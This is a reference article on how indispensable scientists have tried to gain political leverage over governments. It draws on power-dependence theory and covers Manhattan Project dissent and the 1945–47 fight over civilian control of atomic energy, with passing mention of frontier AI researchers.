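# The political leverage of indispensable scientists, from nuclear weapons to frontier AI

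## What gives a scientist leverage over a state

Governments and companies sometimes depend on a few people who know how to build something nobody else can. The best-known example is the physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. Researchers at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general AI models, may be a current one. Such people's leverage is their ability to change what a government or employer does by giving or withholding work it needs. Scientists have tried to use it in disputes over who should control atomic energy and, more recently, over what armed forces may do with AI.

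A laboratory that loses a weapon designer can usually find or train another. A scientist is indispensable only if the laboratory cannot find or train a replacement in time and at a cost it will accept. The replacement time is how long the laboratory needs to restore the lost work, whether through other people, documents or machines. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a job and from colleagues, lengthens that time because written instructions do not fully convey it. A newcomer who has every document may still need months beside someone who has done the work.

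### Being needed, being consulted and being obeyed

A government needs scientists when it cannot get their work elsewhere, consults them when it asks for their opinion, and obeys them when it does what they want despite having preferred something else. People who write about influential scientists often treat these as the same thing, although each can happen without the others.

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. If a physicist recommends a ban on nuclear tests to a president who already favours one, the recommendation may be useful to the president, but it is not evidence that the physicist has power, because there was no resistance to overcome.

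A scientist can also change policy by persuading people. This influence does not depend on withholding anything, and a well-informed outsider could have it too. Persuasion and leverage are hard to distinguish in practice, since officials may listen more patiently to someone whose work they need. A rough test is whether officials would have given the same answer to an equally good argument from someone they could easily replace.

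Consultation can even weaken an expert's position. Weber's chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (translated 1968) describes rulers who had come to depend on specialists and feared losing control to them. These rulers formed standing councils, which gave experts access to the ruler but also gave them rivals. The rulers drew on the members' knowledge and used each expert to keep the others in check.

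### Power as the other side's dependence

Why should being needed produce any power at all? The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the answer that most later work starts from. He objected to the habit of treating power as a personal trait. The same person may dominate one colleague and defer to another, so it means little to call someone powerful without naming the people over whom he has power. Emerson placed power in the relation between two parties, and made it equal to dependence:

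Pab = Dba (the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A)

Pba = Dab (the power of B over A equals the dependence of A on B)

A government's dependence on a weapons scientist rises with how much it wants the weapon and falls with the availability of other ways to get it, taking into account what those alternatives would require. Emerson did not specify how these two variables combine, which he considered a question for research, so his equations give the direction of each effect but not its size.

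The scientist may also depend on the government for a salary, a laboratory and the chance to do interesting physics. Emerson defined a party's power advantage as its power minus the other side's. A physicist whom the government badly needs may therefore have a lot of power over it but no advantage, if there is nowhere else to do physics.

Emerson treats power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side demands something the other would rather refuse. This makes the historical record hard to interpret, because scientists who never asked for anything may have had great leverage or none.

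Emerson asked whether people value physicists above plumbers because physics contributes more to society or because physicists are harder to replace. He thought scarcity was the decisive factor, and that beliefs about importance resulted from it.

He also expected lopsided relations to change. The stronger party is tempted to use its advantage, and the weaker one looks for relief. Emerson derived four ways of restoring balance, and a government that depends too heavily on its scientists could try any of them:

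- It can want the weapon less.
- It can find or train other people who are able to build it.
- It can give the scientists status, so that they have more to lose by leaving.
- It can close off the scientists' alternatives, for instance by agreeing with other employers not to hire them.

Giving scientists status may reduce their leverage over a state. Emerson observed that many people value prestige highly and that it is easy to give. In a hypothetical example, a group depends on its best member at a level of 5, while that member depends on the group at a level of only 1. Honours raise the member's dependence on the group to 5, which removes the group's disadvantage without replacing anyone. Membership of a presidential advisory committee could plausibly have the same effect on a physicist.

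Emerson associated the last operation, closing off alternatives, with coalitions. Weaker parties who each face a stronger one separately can combine and face it as a single actor, and he gave organised labour as an example. Scientists can do this against an employer who could manage without any one of them, but employers can also combine against scientists whose skills are scarce.

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues tried to explain why some departments of an organisation have more power than others. They proposed that a department's power comes from a combination of three things: it copes with uncertainty on behalf of the rest, its work is central to what other departments do, and nobody can easily substitute for it. On this account, a unique expert working on a side problem has little power, and so does a group that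 does essential work but is easy to replace.

The 1971 paper set out a hypothesis, which was tested separately. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a 1989 recollection, David Hickson traced the idea to the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. Hickson's team tested it on small breweries and then on packaging factories, chosen because each had the same easily understood departments, and he reported clear results. Later support was less consistent. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. *Intraorganizational power in high technology organizations* found that people in high-technology firms saw research and development as the most powerful department, whereas earlier studies of traditional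 industries had found that sales dominated.

Astley and Zajac (1990) argued in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange* that a department's power comes from its place in the whole flow of work, and that adding up dependencies between pairs of departments misses this. The argument also applies to a weapons laboratory, where a dozen other groups may be unable to proceed without the metallurgy group, even if the minister has never heard of it.

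None of this research measured influence over a state. A research department can get all the funding it asks for and still have no say in how the organisation uses its results, which is usually what politically active scientists have cared about.

### Weber's objection

Decades before Emerson, Weber argued that being needed does not imply having power. Some in the workers' movement believed that the economy's need for workers would make them politically strong. Weber replied that slaves should then have been just as strong wherever an economy ran on slave labour. He applied the same reasoning to civil servants, whose growing numbers and indispensability did not determine how much weight their opinions would carry.

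Weber considered the power of a fully developed bureaucracy to be very great, and compared its political master to a dilettante facing an expert. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials treated them as the passing notions of an amateur and ignored them. Weber claimed only that officials' being needed could not by itself explain such cases.

Emerson's theory can answer part of the objection. Slave owners depended on slaves as a class but seldom on a particular person, while each enslaved person depended on the owner for food and for safety from the owner's own violence, so owners had overwhelmingly more power. The rest of the objection concerns Emerson's passing assumption that each party can to some degree grant or deny what the other wants. Someone who cannot refuse to work has nothing to bargain with, however valuable the work. Being needed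 gives people leverage only if they are free to leave, can act together, and ask for something the other side can give.

**Freedom to leave** depends partly on law and partly on money. Weber noted that only officials with independent means could afford to risk their posts, and that a ruler gained strength by recruiting people without property and having a queue of candidates for promotion. Consistent with this, Emerson reported an experimental result that people conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them. Scientists face an additional obstacle, which Weber saw in the research institutes of his day. Because the institute owns the equipment, researchers are cut off from their means of production, much as factory workers are. A physicist who resigns loses access to the reactor, and an AI researcher loses access to the compute (chips and processing time) needed to train a large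 model.

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation because you object to it, and voice means staying and trying to change it. Each can weaken the other. Hirschman pointed to cases in which the most valuable members left, which did nothing to improve the organisation and deprived those who remained of their strongest advocates.

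The political scientist Scott Gehlbach later formalized Hirschman's argument. In his model, exit causes losses, and leaders and members are jointly better off if the members stay. Leaders can prevent exit by changing policy. Voice takes resources to develop, but it gives members a share of the joint gain from avoiding exit, and leaders may suppress it for that reason. The model suggests that scientists gain most when they could credibly leave but have not yet done so. After they leave, the employer has reason to bargain only as long as it wants them back.

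**Acting together** matters because one resignation rarely stops a large project. The best evidence on who manages it comes from American labour history rather than science. Medici, who studied mass immigration in the early twentieth century, noted that a larger supply of labour could push workers to organise to defend their jobs, but also made it cheaper for employers to replace the uncooperative and break strikes. Which effect was stronger depended on workers' skill. According to an article in ProMarket, craft workers, whom newcomers could not immediately replace, formed and joined unions, while labourers struggled to sustain theirs. Overall, average union membership between 1900 and 1920 would have been about 22% lower without immigration. The craft unions also prolonged the scarcity they depended on by keeping newcomers from learning the trade.

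The number of scientists also matters, though more is not always better. Schmick (2018), in *Collective Action and the Origins of the American Labor Movement*, compared American counties around 1900 and found that unions and strikes were more likely where the group of workers was of intermediate size and the group of employers was large. We can't safely infer a precise optimal number of scientists from this.

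Leverage requires **a demand the other side can grant**, which is the condition campaigners most easily overlook. A company director can cancel a contract, and a government can move an agency from military to civilian hands, but neither can end an arms race alone. Even a feasible demand can fail, because a calculating employer will let people go if granting their demand would do more harm to the employer than losing them.

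### A simple formula

Bargaining power, in a definition that Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applies to AI workers, is the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. A rough formula covers the costs imposed. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no published study:

expected pressure = chance that enough people act together × cost per month of lost work × replacement time in months

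Suppose a laboratory's director thinks there is a 50% chance that enough designers would walk out together to halt the project if their demand is refused. Rebuilding the team would take 12 months, and each month of lost work would cost $20 million. The expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × $20 million × 12, or $120 million. If meeting the demand would cost $80 million, the director can expect to save money by conceding.

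If the replacement time halves, perhaps because a second laboratory has trained its own designers or the first has written its methods down properly, the pressure drops to 0.5 × $20 million × 6, or $60 million. Refusing is now the cheaper option, even though the designers are as skilled and determined as before.

Splitting the group can weaken its leverage more. If half the designers disagree with the demand, the chance of a walkout large enough to halt the project might fall from 50% to 10%, which reduces the pressure to $24 million. If the chance stays at 50% but only half the team would leave, those who stay can keep part of the work moving and train the newcomers. If that cuts the monthly loss to $10 million and the replacement time to six months, the pressure is $30 million.

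This arithmetic simplifies any real dispute. The three quantities affect one another, since an employer who hears of a possible walkout has a reason to start training replacements at once. Monthly losses also usually vary. A three-month delay may do little harm in peacetime but a great deal when a rival is close to finishing. The formula also leaves out what the scientists stand to lose and a government's option of forbidding the walkout.

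### Four questions for each case

The historical cases differ in almost every detail, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. **Who was needed?** The answer may be one person, a team or a whole profession, and the people who speak in public are not always the ones whose work the state cannot do without.
2. **For what were they needed?** A government may need physicists to design a bomb and have no need of them in deciding where to use it.
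3. **Who could replace them?** Candidates include colleagues who disagree with them, younger scientists, foreign specialists and machines. How long the change would take matters as much as whether it is possible.
4. **What did they get?** The answer has to compare what they asked for with what the government or employer did, and consider whether it would have done the same without them.

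## Scientists inside the bomb project, 1939 to 1945

Governments have probably never needed physicists more than they did during the Second World War. Nobody had built an atomic bomb, so governments had no instructions to follow and no experienced designers to hire. Germany's failure to build one suggests how much depended on a small group of scientists. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other researchers cited before 1933 emigrated. Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. Ord thinks that if a bomb was out of Germany's reach, the main reason was the shortage of exceptional scientists.

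The US government needed scientists enough to hire some it distrusted. Army intelligence advised against employing two refugees, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, on secret work. It wrongly called Fermi a Fascist and Szilard pro-German. The New York Review of Books comments that there would have been no bomb if anyone had followed this advice. Both men were hired, but neither gained the influence over the bomb's use that Szilard in particular spent the war seeking.

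### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In August 1939 he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it because he was more influential than Szilard. The letter warned that uranium might be used to build enormously powerful bombs and that Germany might already be working on them. Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it that autumn, and Roosevelt told an aide to set up a program.

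In a note with the letter, Szilard had suggested appointing someone to connect the administration with the physicists, and implicitly recommended himself. Roosevelt's administration instead created a committee under Lyman Briggs, a veteran of the federal research bureaucracy. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), the committee's Army member told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. The committee approved only $6,000 for research and took months to pay it.

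In the spring of 1940, when the money had still not arrived, Szilard drafted another letter for Einstein. It warned the White House that Szilard would publish a paper explaining how a chain reaction in uranium could work unless the funds came. He and Fermi soon received their money, as The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts. Szilard was threatening to publish rather than to stop working, and Washington had reason to want his findings kept secret. But he was apparently asking only for money that the committee had already promised, so the episode is weak evidence that the tactic could have won anything larger.

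Large-scale funding followed a 1941 British report that concluded a bomb was feasible within about two years. Briggs filed his copy away without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed the case in Washington. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the next three. Ord still credits Szilard most for getting the government involved at all, whereas Palladium credits the British for the program that built the bomb.

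### Bush, Groves and the rules of the project

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research agency, took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941 and mentioned that scientists in Britain also gave advice on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want that arrangement. He reserved such decisions for himself and a small policy group, which included Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, but none of the physicists working on the bomb. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. According to Ord, Bush's diaries make clear that he did this partly to silence Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who became director of the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked.

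Bush's agency received a flood of proposals, and everyone who submitted one called it vital to the war. He insisted on official channels because he thought a large organisation would stop working if people could get decisions changed by going around it.

Szilard never accepted this. He worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, which designed the reactors that produced plutonium for bombs. He objected to compartmentalization, the Army's restrictions on what each research group could learn about the others' work, and to the scientists' lack of say over how the government would use the result. Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, recalled in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* that Conant had warned that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project. Szilard's objections didn't change how the project worked,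 and Groves put him under surveillance and considered imprisoning him.

Some of Szilard's Chicago colleagues wanted scientists to have more control after the war too. In *Nucleonics*, Eilbert (2025) describes a 1944 proposal by the theoretical physicist Lothar Nordheim for a national body of scientific advisers to oversee nuclear research. Nordheim argued that scientists would be the only group with real information and no direct bias.

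### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr had better access than Szilard and, among physicists, a reputation second only to Einstein's. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he visited Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and became convinced that an arms race with the Soviet Union would follow. He wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it and to begin negotiating international control. He proposed that countries would have to be open about their industry and military preparations in return for a guarantee of common security. He thought scientists could make the first unofficial contacts.

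Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter put these ideas to Roosevelt in March 1944, according to johnw's *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*. Bohr then met Winston Churchill, who rejected the ideas outright. Roosevelt was friendlier when Bohr met him that summer. He agreed that the Allies should approach the Soviets and expected Churchill to come around.

In September, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed in a short secret memorandum to keep the project secret, continue developing nuclear weapons after the war, and put Bohr under surveillance. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

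Roosevelt had been warm earlier but had not committed himself to anything. Neither he nor Churchill seems to have worried about losing Bohr's help with the bomb, and Churchill feared that Bohr might leak secrets. Ord points out that the Allies would have lost little by sharing the news, because Soviet spies had already obtained much of the information, but he doubts that anyone can know whether Bohr's plan would have prevented the Cold War.

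### The dispute over Japan

Germany surrendered in May 1945. Later that month Szilard tried to see the new president, Harry Truman. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote afterwards that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made a bad impression.

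Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired and which advised on atomic policy. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), a group under the physicist James Franck began its own study only after Compton brought this news to Chicago. Franck's group was therefore trying to reverse a recommendation the government's advisers had already made.

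*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise atomic attack would be a mistake whether or not international control was achievable. If it was achievable, a country that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others to trust it. The report recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, the United States would still gain by delaying the arms race, because it would soon be able to make many more bombs and rivals would move more slowly while unsure that the weapon worked. The report estimated that other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

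The report accepted that the United States might bomb Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. American Diplomacy's *False Dissenters* (2001) argues that historians have often mistaken this kind of conditional opposition for a complete rejection of the bomb.

The Scientific Panel advising Stimson's committee consisted of Fermi, Lawrence, Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. The committee asked the panel whether a demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The four scientists replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". On 21 June, the committee reaffirmed its recommendation to use the bomb on a war plant with other buildings around it, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

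Von Hippel objects that the committee asked the panel too narrow a question. It asked only whether a demonstration would work on Japan, while Franck's group was mainly worried about how a surprise attack on Japan would affect the Soviet Union. Still, the panel's answer allowed Stimson to reject the Franck Report while following expert advice.

### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to find out what its scientists thought. Section chiefs showed their groups five possible courses of action, and each person put the number of the one they preferred in an envelope. According to Ptak (2008), about 250 scientists were asked and 150 answered. Daniels (1945) reported the results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

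| What should the United States do with the weapon? | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
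| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the weapon in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could find support in these numbers. About 85% chose something other than immediate full use, but 87% chose an option that allowed full use eventually. The most popular option was the vaguest, because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from a blast over open country to an attack on a naval base. The poll covered only one laboratory, so it doesn't show what people at Los Alamos thought.

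Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition. He had realised a test was near when the project suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signers including Szilard and was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full surrender terms and had refused them, and even then to weigh the danger of an arms race.

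The petition went up the chain of command, from Compton to the Army. Groves held it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where it stayed. Truman almost certainly never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Ord writes that it failed to reach Truman because it went through Byrnes, but Szilard had met Byrnes seven weeks before the petition. According to Ord, the petition's main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the signers.

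### Why the scientists had so little say

Groves could do without those people because the Met Lab had largely finished its part. Its reactor designs were complete and the plants that used them were running. Los Alamos was still rushing to finish the bombs, so the Army now needed its scientists more than those at the Met Lab, where objections were strongest.

Compartmentalization made it hard for the two groups to combine. It may also have prolonged the fear of a German bomb, which had brought many of the scientists into the project. Hitler had decided against a large bomb program in June 1942, and American intelligence had concluded by late 1944 that Germany had no serious project. Yet Franck and colleagues wrote that they had feared a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe. While scientists held that fear, refusing to work seemed likely to help Hitler.

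The scientists reacted differently to the end of the German threat. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb in war might make nuclear peace more likely by showing people how terrible it was. Others at the laboratory were too busy to reconsider their involvement. Richard Feynman later said that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

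Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the British program out of fear of a Nazi bomb, reconsidered and left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that the Germans had no serious project. He also recalled hearing Groves say that the bomb's new purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Von Hippel calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat did not publish his account until 1985, and he acknowledged leaving out personal considerations that had also mattered. His departure did not noticeably slow the work, and because he left quietly and alone, it put no pressure on anyone to change policy.

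### Was their leverage ever tried?

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from these failures that prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, and that people who want to affect decisions reliably must make the decisions themselves. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, a review of their report, accepts that would-be advisers need to understand the institutions they deal with, but is not fully convinced that they must become the decision-makers.

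Bohr's case supports the first part of the claim about as well as one case can, since he had all four advantages and still ended up under surveillance. The second part is harder to establish. Oliphant and Lawrence changed policy in 1941 without holding the power to decide, but they were asking for a faster weapon, which the government turned out to want. Bush did become a decision-maker, but through access and persuasion. He won Roosevelt's approval for a new research agency in a meeting of less than ten minutes, and he generally left decisions about how the bomb was used to the politicians and generals. The failed attempts all asked leaders to accept military or diplomatic risks they had already decided against, and most came very late.

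Bohr wrote memoranda, Franck's committee wrote a report, and the signers of Szilard's petition asked the president to consider their views, but none of them tested their leverage by withholding work or threatening to. The idea of refusing to work was available to them. In July 1945 Groves, who was looking for evidence against Szilard, wrote to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) includes Lindemann's recollection that before the war Szilard had favoured an agreement among scientists not to help anyone use chain reactions to kill.

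Such an agreement would have had the most force before the project began. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the United States would not have made such an enormous effort without the many scientists who pressed for it and volunteered, and that they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. But scientists also feared a German bomb most at that time. The next best opportunity was probably between late 1944, when those who had seen the intelligence knew the German threat had faded, and the spring of 1945, when the Army still needed Los Alamos to finish the plutonium bomb.

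Even then, a refusal might not have saved Hiroshima. The hardest remaining design problem was implosion, which meant setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. The uranium bomb used a much simpler mechanism, and by the end of the war American plants were producing enough uranium for about one bomb every two months. If the implosion specialists had stopped work and nobody had replaced them, the Army could still have dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima, but it would have had no plutonium bomb for Nagasaki three days later. The government could also have responded with force, since Groves had already considered imprisoning Szilard for much less.

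## The campaign for civilian control, 1945 to 1947

When the war ended, the United States had no law on who should control atomic energy, so General Groves and the Army kept running the laboratories. Manhattan Project scientists had failed to influence how the government used the bomb, but they could now speak in public and lobby Congress. Within a year they helped to defeat a bill the War Department had drafted and to put a civilian agency in charge.

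### The War Department's bill

After the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists formed associations at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. They stayed quiet in public for two months at the War Department's request, according to Drueding's thesis *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), which relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard history of the movement. On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the department's bill, which the associations opposed.

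The May-Johnson bill provided for a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run it day to day. The bill neither required nor forbade military officers in those two posts. The physicist Herbert Anderson reported that people at the Met Lab expected an Army man as administrator, a Navy man as his deputy, and commissioners too busy with their other jobs to restrain them. Drueding thinks the scientists read more into the text than was there, and she does not consider the bill an open attempt at military control.

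The commission would have had authority over any research involving splitting or transmuting atoms, on any scale. Breaking a security rule could bring a $100,000 fine and ten years in prison (five years, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). But the scientists were most alarmed that the bill made no allowance for international control and hardly mentioned peaceful uses. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said that if he were a scientist abroad, he would conclude from the bill that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

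May held a single day of hearings, at which Groves, Bush and Conant testified. Two days later Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence sent a telegram supporting the bill, arguing that work in the field would stall until Congress passed legislation. Compton, the fourth member of the wartime Scientific Panel, did not sign and later criticised the security provisions.

Opposition to the bill varied with how the Army had treated each laboratory. Chicago and Oak Ridge had worked under strict compartmentalization and were the most hostile. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists be free to discuss their work with one another, and many of them accepted his assurance that he was getting the bill improved. Los Alamos, the laboratory the government needed most, was therefore slower to oppose the bill than the other two.

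### The scientists' lobby

By the end of October, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Most were young and had held no senior post. Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older.

The Federation began with a small office and one secretary. In early 1946 Time magazine reported that it was almost broke and working from a fifth-floor attic on K Street. Its chairman, William Higinbotham, was working 70 hours a week. Nine in ten of the young scientists had never voted. That January, a Federation witness told senators that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers backed its position, though this was a claim about support, not a count of paying members.

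The scientists visited members of Congress, wrote newspaper articles and asked supporters to send telegrams. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation, joined the campaign, which gave it support well beyond the few places with an atomic laboratory. May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October, and Szilard and Anderson testified against the bill. The bill's supporters also organised, and about 200 people in the Los Angeles area, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter in its favour and were careful to call themselves private citizens.

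The Truman administration began to withdraw its support in early November. By December the bill faced so much opposition in the Senate that it never came up for discussion there.

### McMahon's alternative

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had meanwhile persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, with himself as chairman. The physicist Edward Condon advised it, and scientists taught the senators basic nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill. A young lawyer on the committee's staff had drafted it, with considerable influence from the Chicago scientists.

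| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act of 1 August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Role of the armed forces | Officers could hold the top two posts | No formal role | A liaison committee, and an officer as head of the weapons division |
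| Secrecy | Commission could ban the release of any information | Information open unless the commission restricted it | Information restricted unless the commission released it |
| Maximum penalties | $300,000 and 30 years for leaks meant to endanger the country | Those already in the Espionage Act | Death for leaks meant to injure the country |
| International agreements | No provision | Would override the law | Commission's program had to be consistent with them |

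According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves objected to the weak security rules, the small military role and civilian custody of the weapons. He also wanted the commissioners to be part-time, because he thought more eminent people would accept the job.

### The spy scare and the Vandenberg compromise

Truman endorsed the main points of McMahon's bill on 31 January 1946. The only serious opposition at the hearings had come from Navy Secretary James Forrestal, who wanted a formal link between the commission and the armed forces.

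On 16 February news broke that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring, and letters to Congress in support of the bill almost stopped. Groves said that Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" had given away more in four weeks than had leaked during the whole war.

In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to look into everything before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to try to change the proposal. He won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, and worked out new wording with Vandenberg that confined the board to military applications and made it answerable to the secretaries of war and the navy. The committee accepted this on 2 April. Some scientists thought Hogness could have got more concessions if he had asked.

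The officers still gained considerable influence. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), the Military Liaison Committee could decide for itself which matters related to military applications, and the commission had to consult it on all of them, including the storage of bombs and the control of information about weapons. The committee had no vote, but it could appeal the commission's actions to the president through the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, and the president's decision was final.

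The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. In the House, Representative J. Parnell Thomas drew attention to alleged subversive activity at Oak Ridge, and members attached 71 amendments before passing it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. The scientists then lobbied the joint committee reconciling the two versions. The committee dropped a House plan to put military men on the commission, but the final text included the death penalty and wide powers for the FBI. Truman signed it on 1 August, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

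The scientists had won civilian control, full-time commissioners and a legal requirement that the commission support outside research. One of the first five commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a physicist from Los Alamos. The law also created a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians to advise on scientific matters.

The scientists' largest concession was on secrecy. In April, Congress renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and changed its starting assumption from sharing information to restricting it. The law called the protected material "Restricted Data". An account published by the Federation of American Scientists describes the Act as the first US statute to set up a program to restrict the spread of information. EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* adds that everyone who worked for the commission or its contractors had to pass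 a security check, a rule that officials later used against some of the scientists.

Civilian custody of the weapons did not last. The Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Truman left almost all of the stockpile with the commission, but from Eisenhower's presidency on, the military obtained nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

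### Did the exodus from Los Alamos decide it?

While Congress argued, the government was losing the people who knew how to build bombs. Los Alamos had 3,000 staff at its wartime peak, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, and 1,200 in 1946, according to Los Alamos Science (1983). The 1946 figure fits the remark in *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), an official account written in 1946 and 1947, that 150 people were about an eighth of the staff. Atomic Archive probably dates the decline too early, since it has the staff down to nearly 1,000 by October 1945. Truslow and Smith report that on 1 October Norris Bradbury, who was about to succeed Oppenheimer as director, was still predicting a fall to about a third of the wartime level. Some 1,600 enlisted technical staff had yet to leave the Army.

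Those who left Los Alamos included eight wartime division leaders, among them Fermi and Hans Bethe, who departed between 1 November 1945 and 8 February 1946. According to a Department of Energy history, keeping staff was Groves's most serious short-term problem. Teller told Time in early 1946 that the situation at Los Alamos was "catastrophic" and that the few scientists who remained would leave too unless the Army made drastic changes.

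Most of those who left were not bargaining over the bill, though the government did need them and their departures looked like leverage. University staff had posts to return to, students wanted to finish their degrees, and salaries were higher elsewhere. The soldiers mostly wanted to get out of uniform. Housing was poor, and in the winter of 1945–46 the town's water pipes froze for weeks. Resentment of Army administration also contributed. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate and one of the movement's leaders, told Time that men were going where they didn't have to pass armed guards. But nobody organised the departures or offered to end them in return for a civilian commission.

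The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Truman's administration started to abandon the May-Johnson bill in early November, when only one of the eight division leaders had left. Staff losses did make it urgent to pass a law, since people could not plan careers at a laboratory with no settled future. But that urgency favored whichever bill could pass soonest, which in October 1945 was May-Johnson, and Oppenheimer supported the bill on those grounds.

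Los Alamos also managed without many of the people it had lost. In July 1946 it supplied the bombs for two tests against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Truslow and Smith regarded this as proof that the laboratory could still make satisfactory weapons after much of its senior staff had left. They also recorded that the tests took up about 150 people for nearly nine months and brought weapons engineering almost to a standstill. Some former staff returned as consultants, so the laboratory could still draw on their knowledge.

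Bradbury slowed the departures by announcing in May that the laboratory would stop paying people's fares home in September, which forced the undecided to choose. But the problem continued after the Act passed. On 24 September the physicist John Manley warned Groves that Los Alamos could no longer maintain the position on additional bombs that the country had advertised to the world, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Production work up for grabs*.

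Public prestige fits the sequence of events better. The May-Johnson bill lost support while letters against it were arriving from all over the country. The secrecy rules in McMahon's bill became harsher after the spy scare had stopped the letters supporting it. The scientists did not have to threaten to stop work to use this prestige. They were famous because they had built the bomb, and they would have remained famous even if the laboratories had replaced them all.

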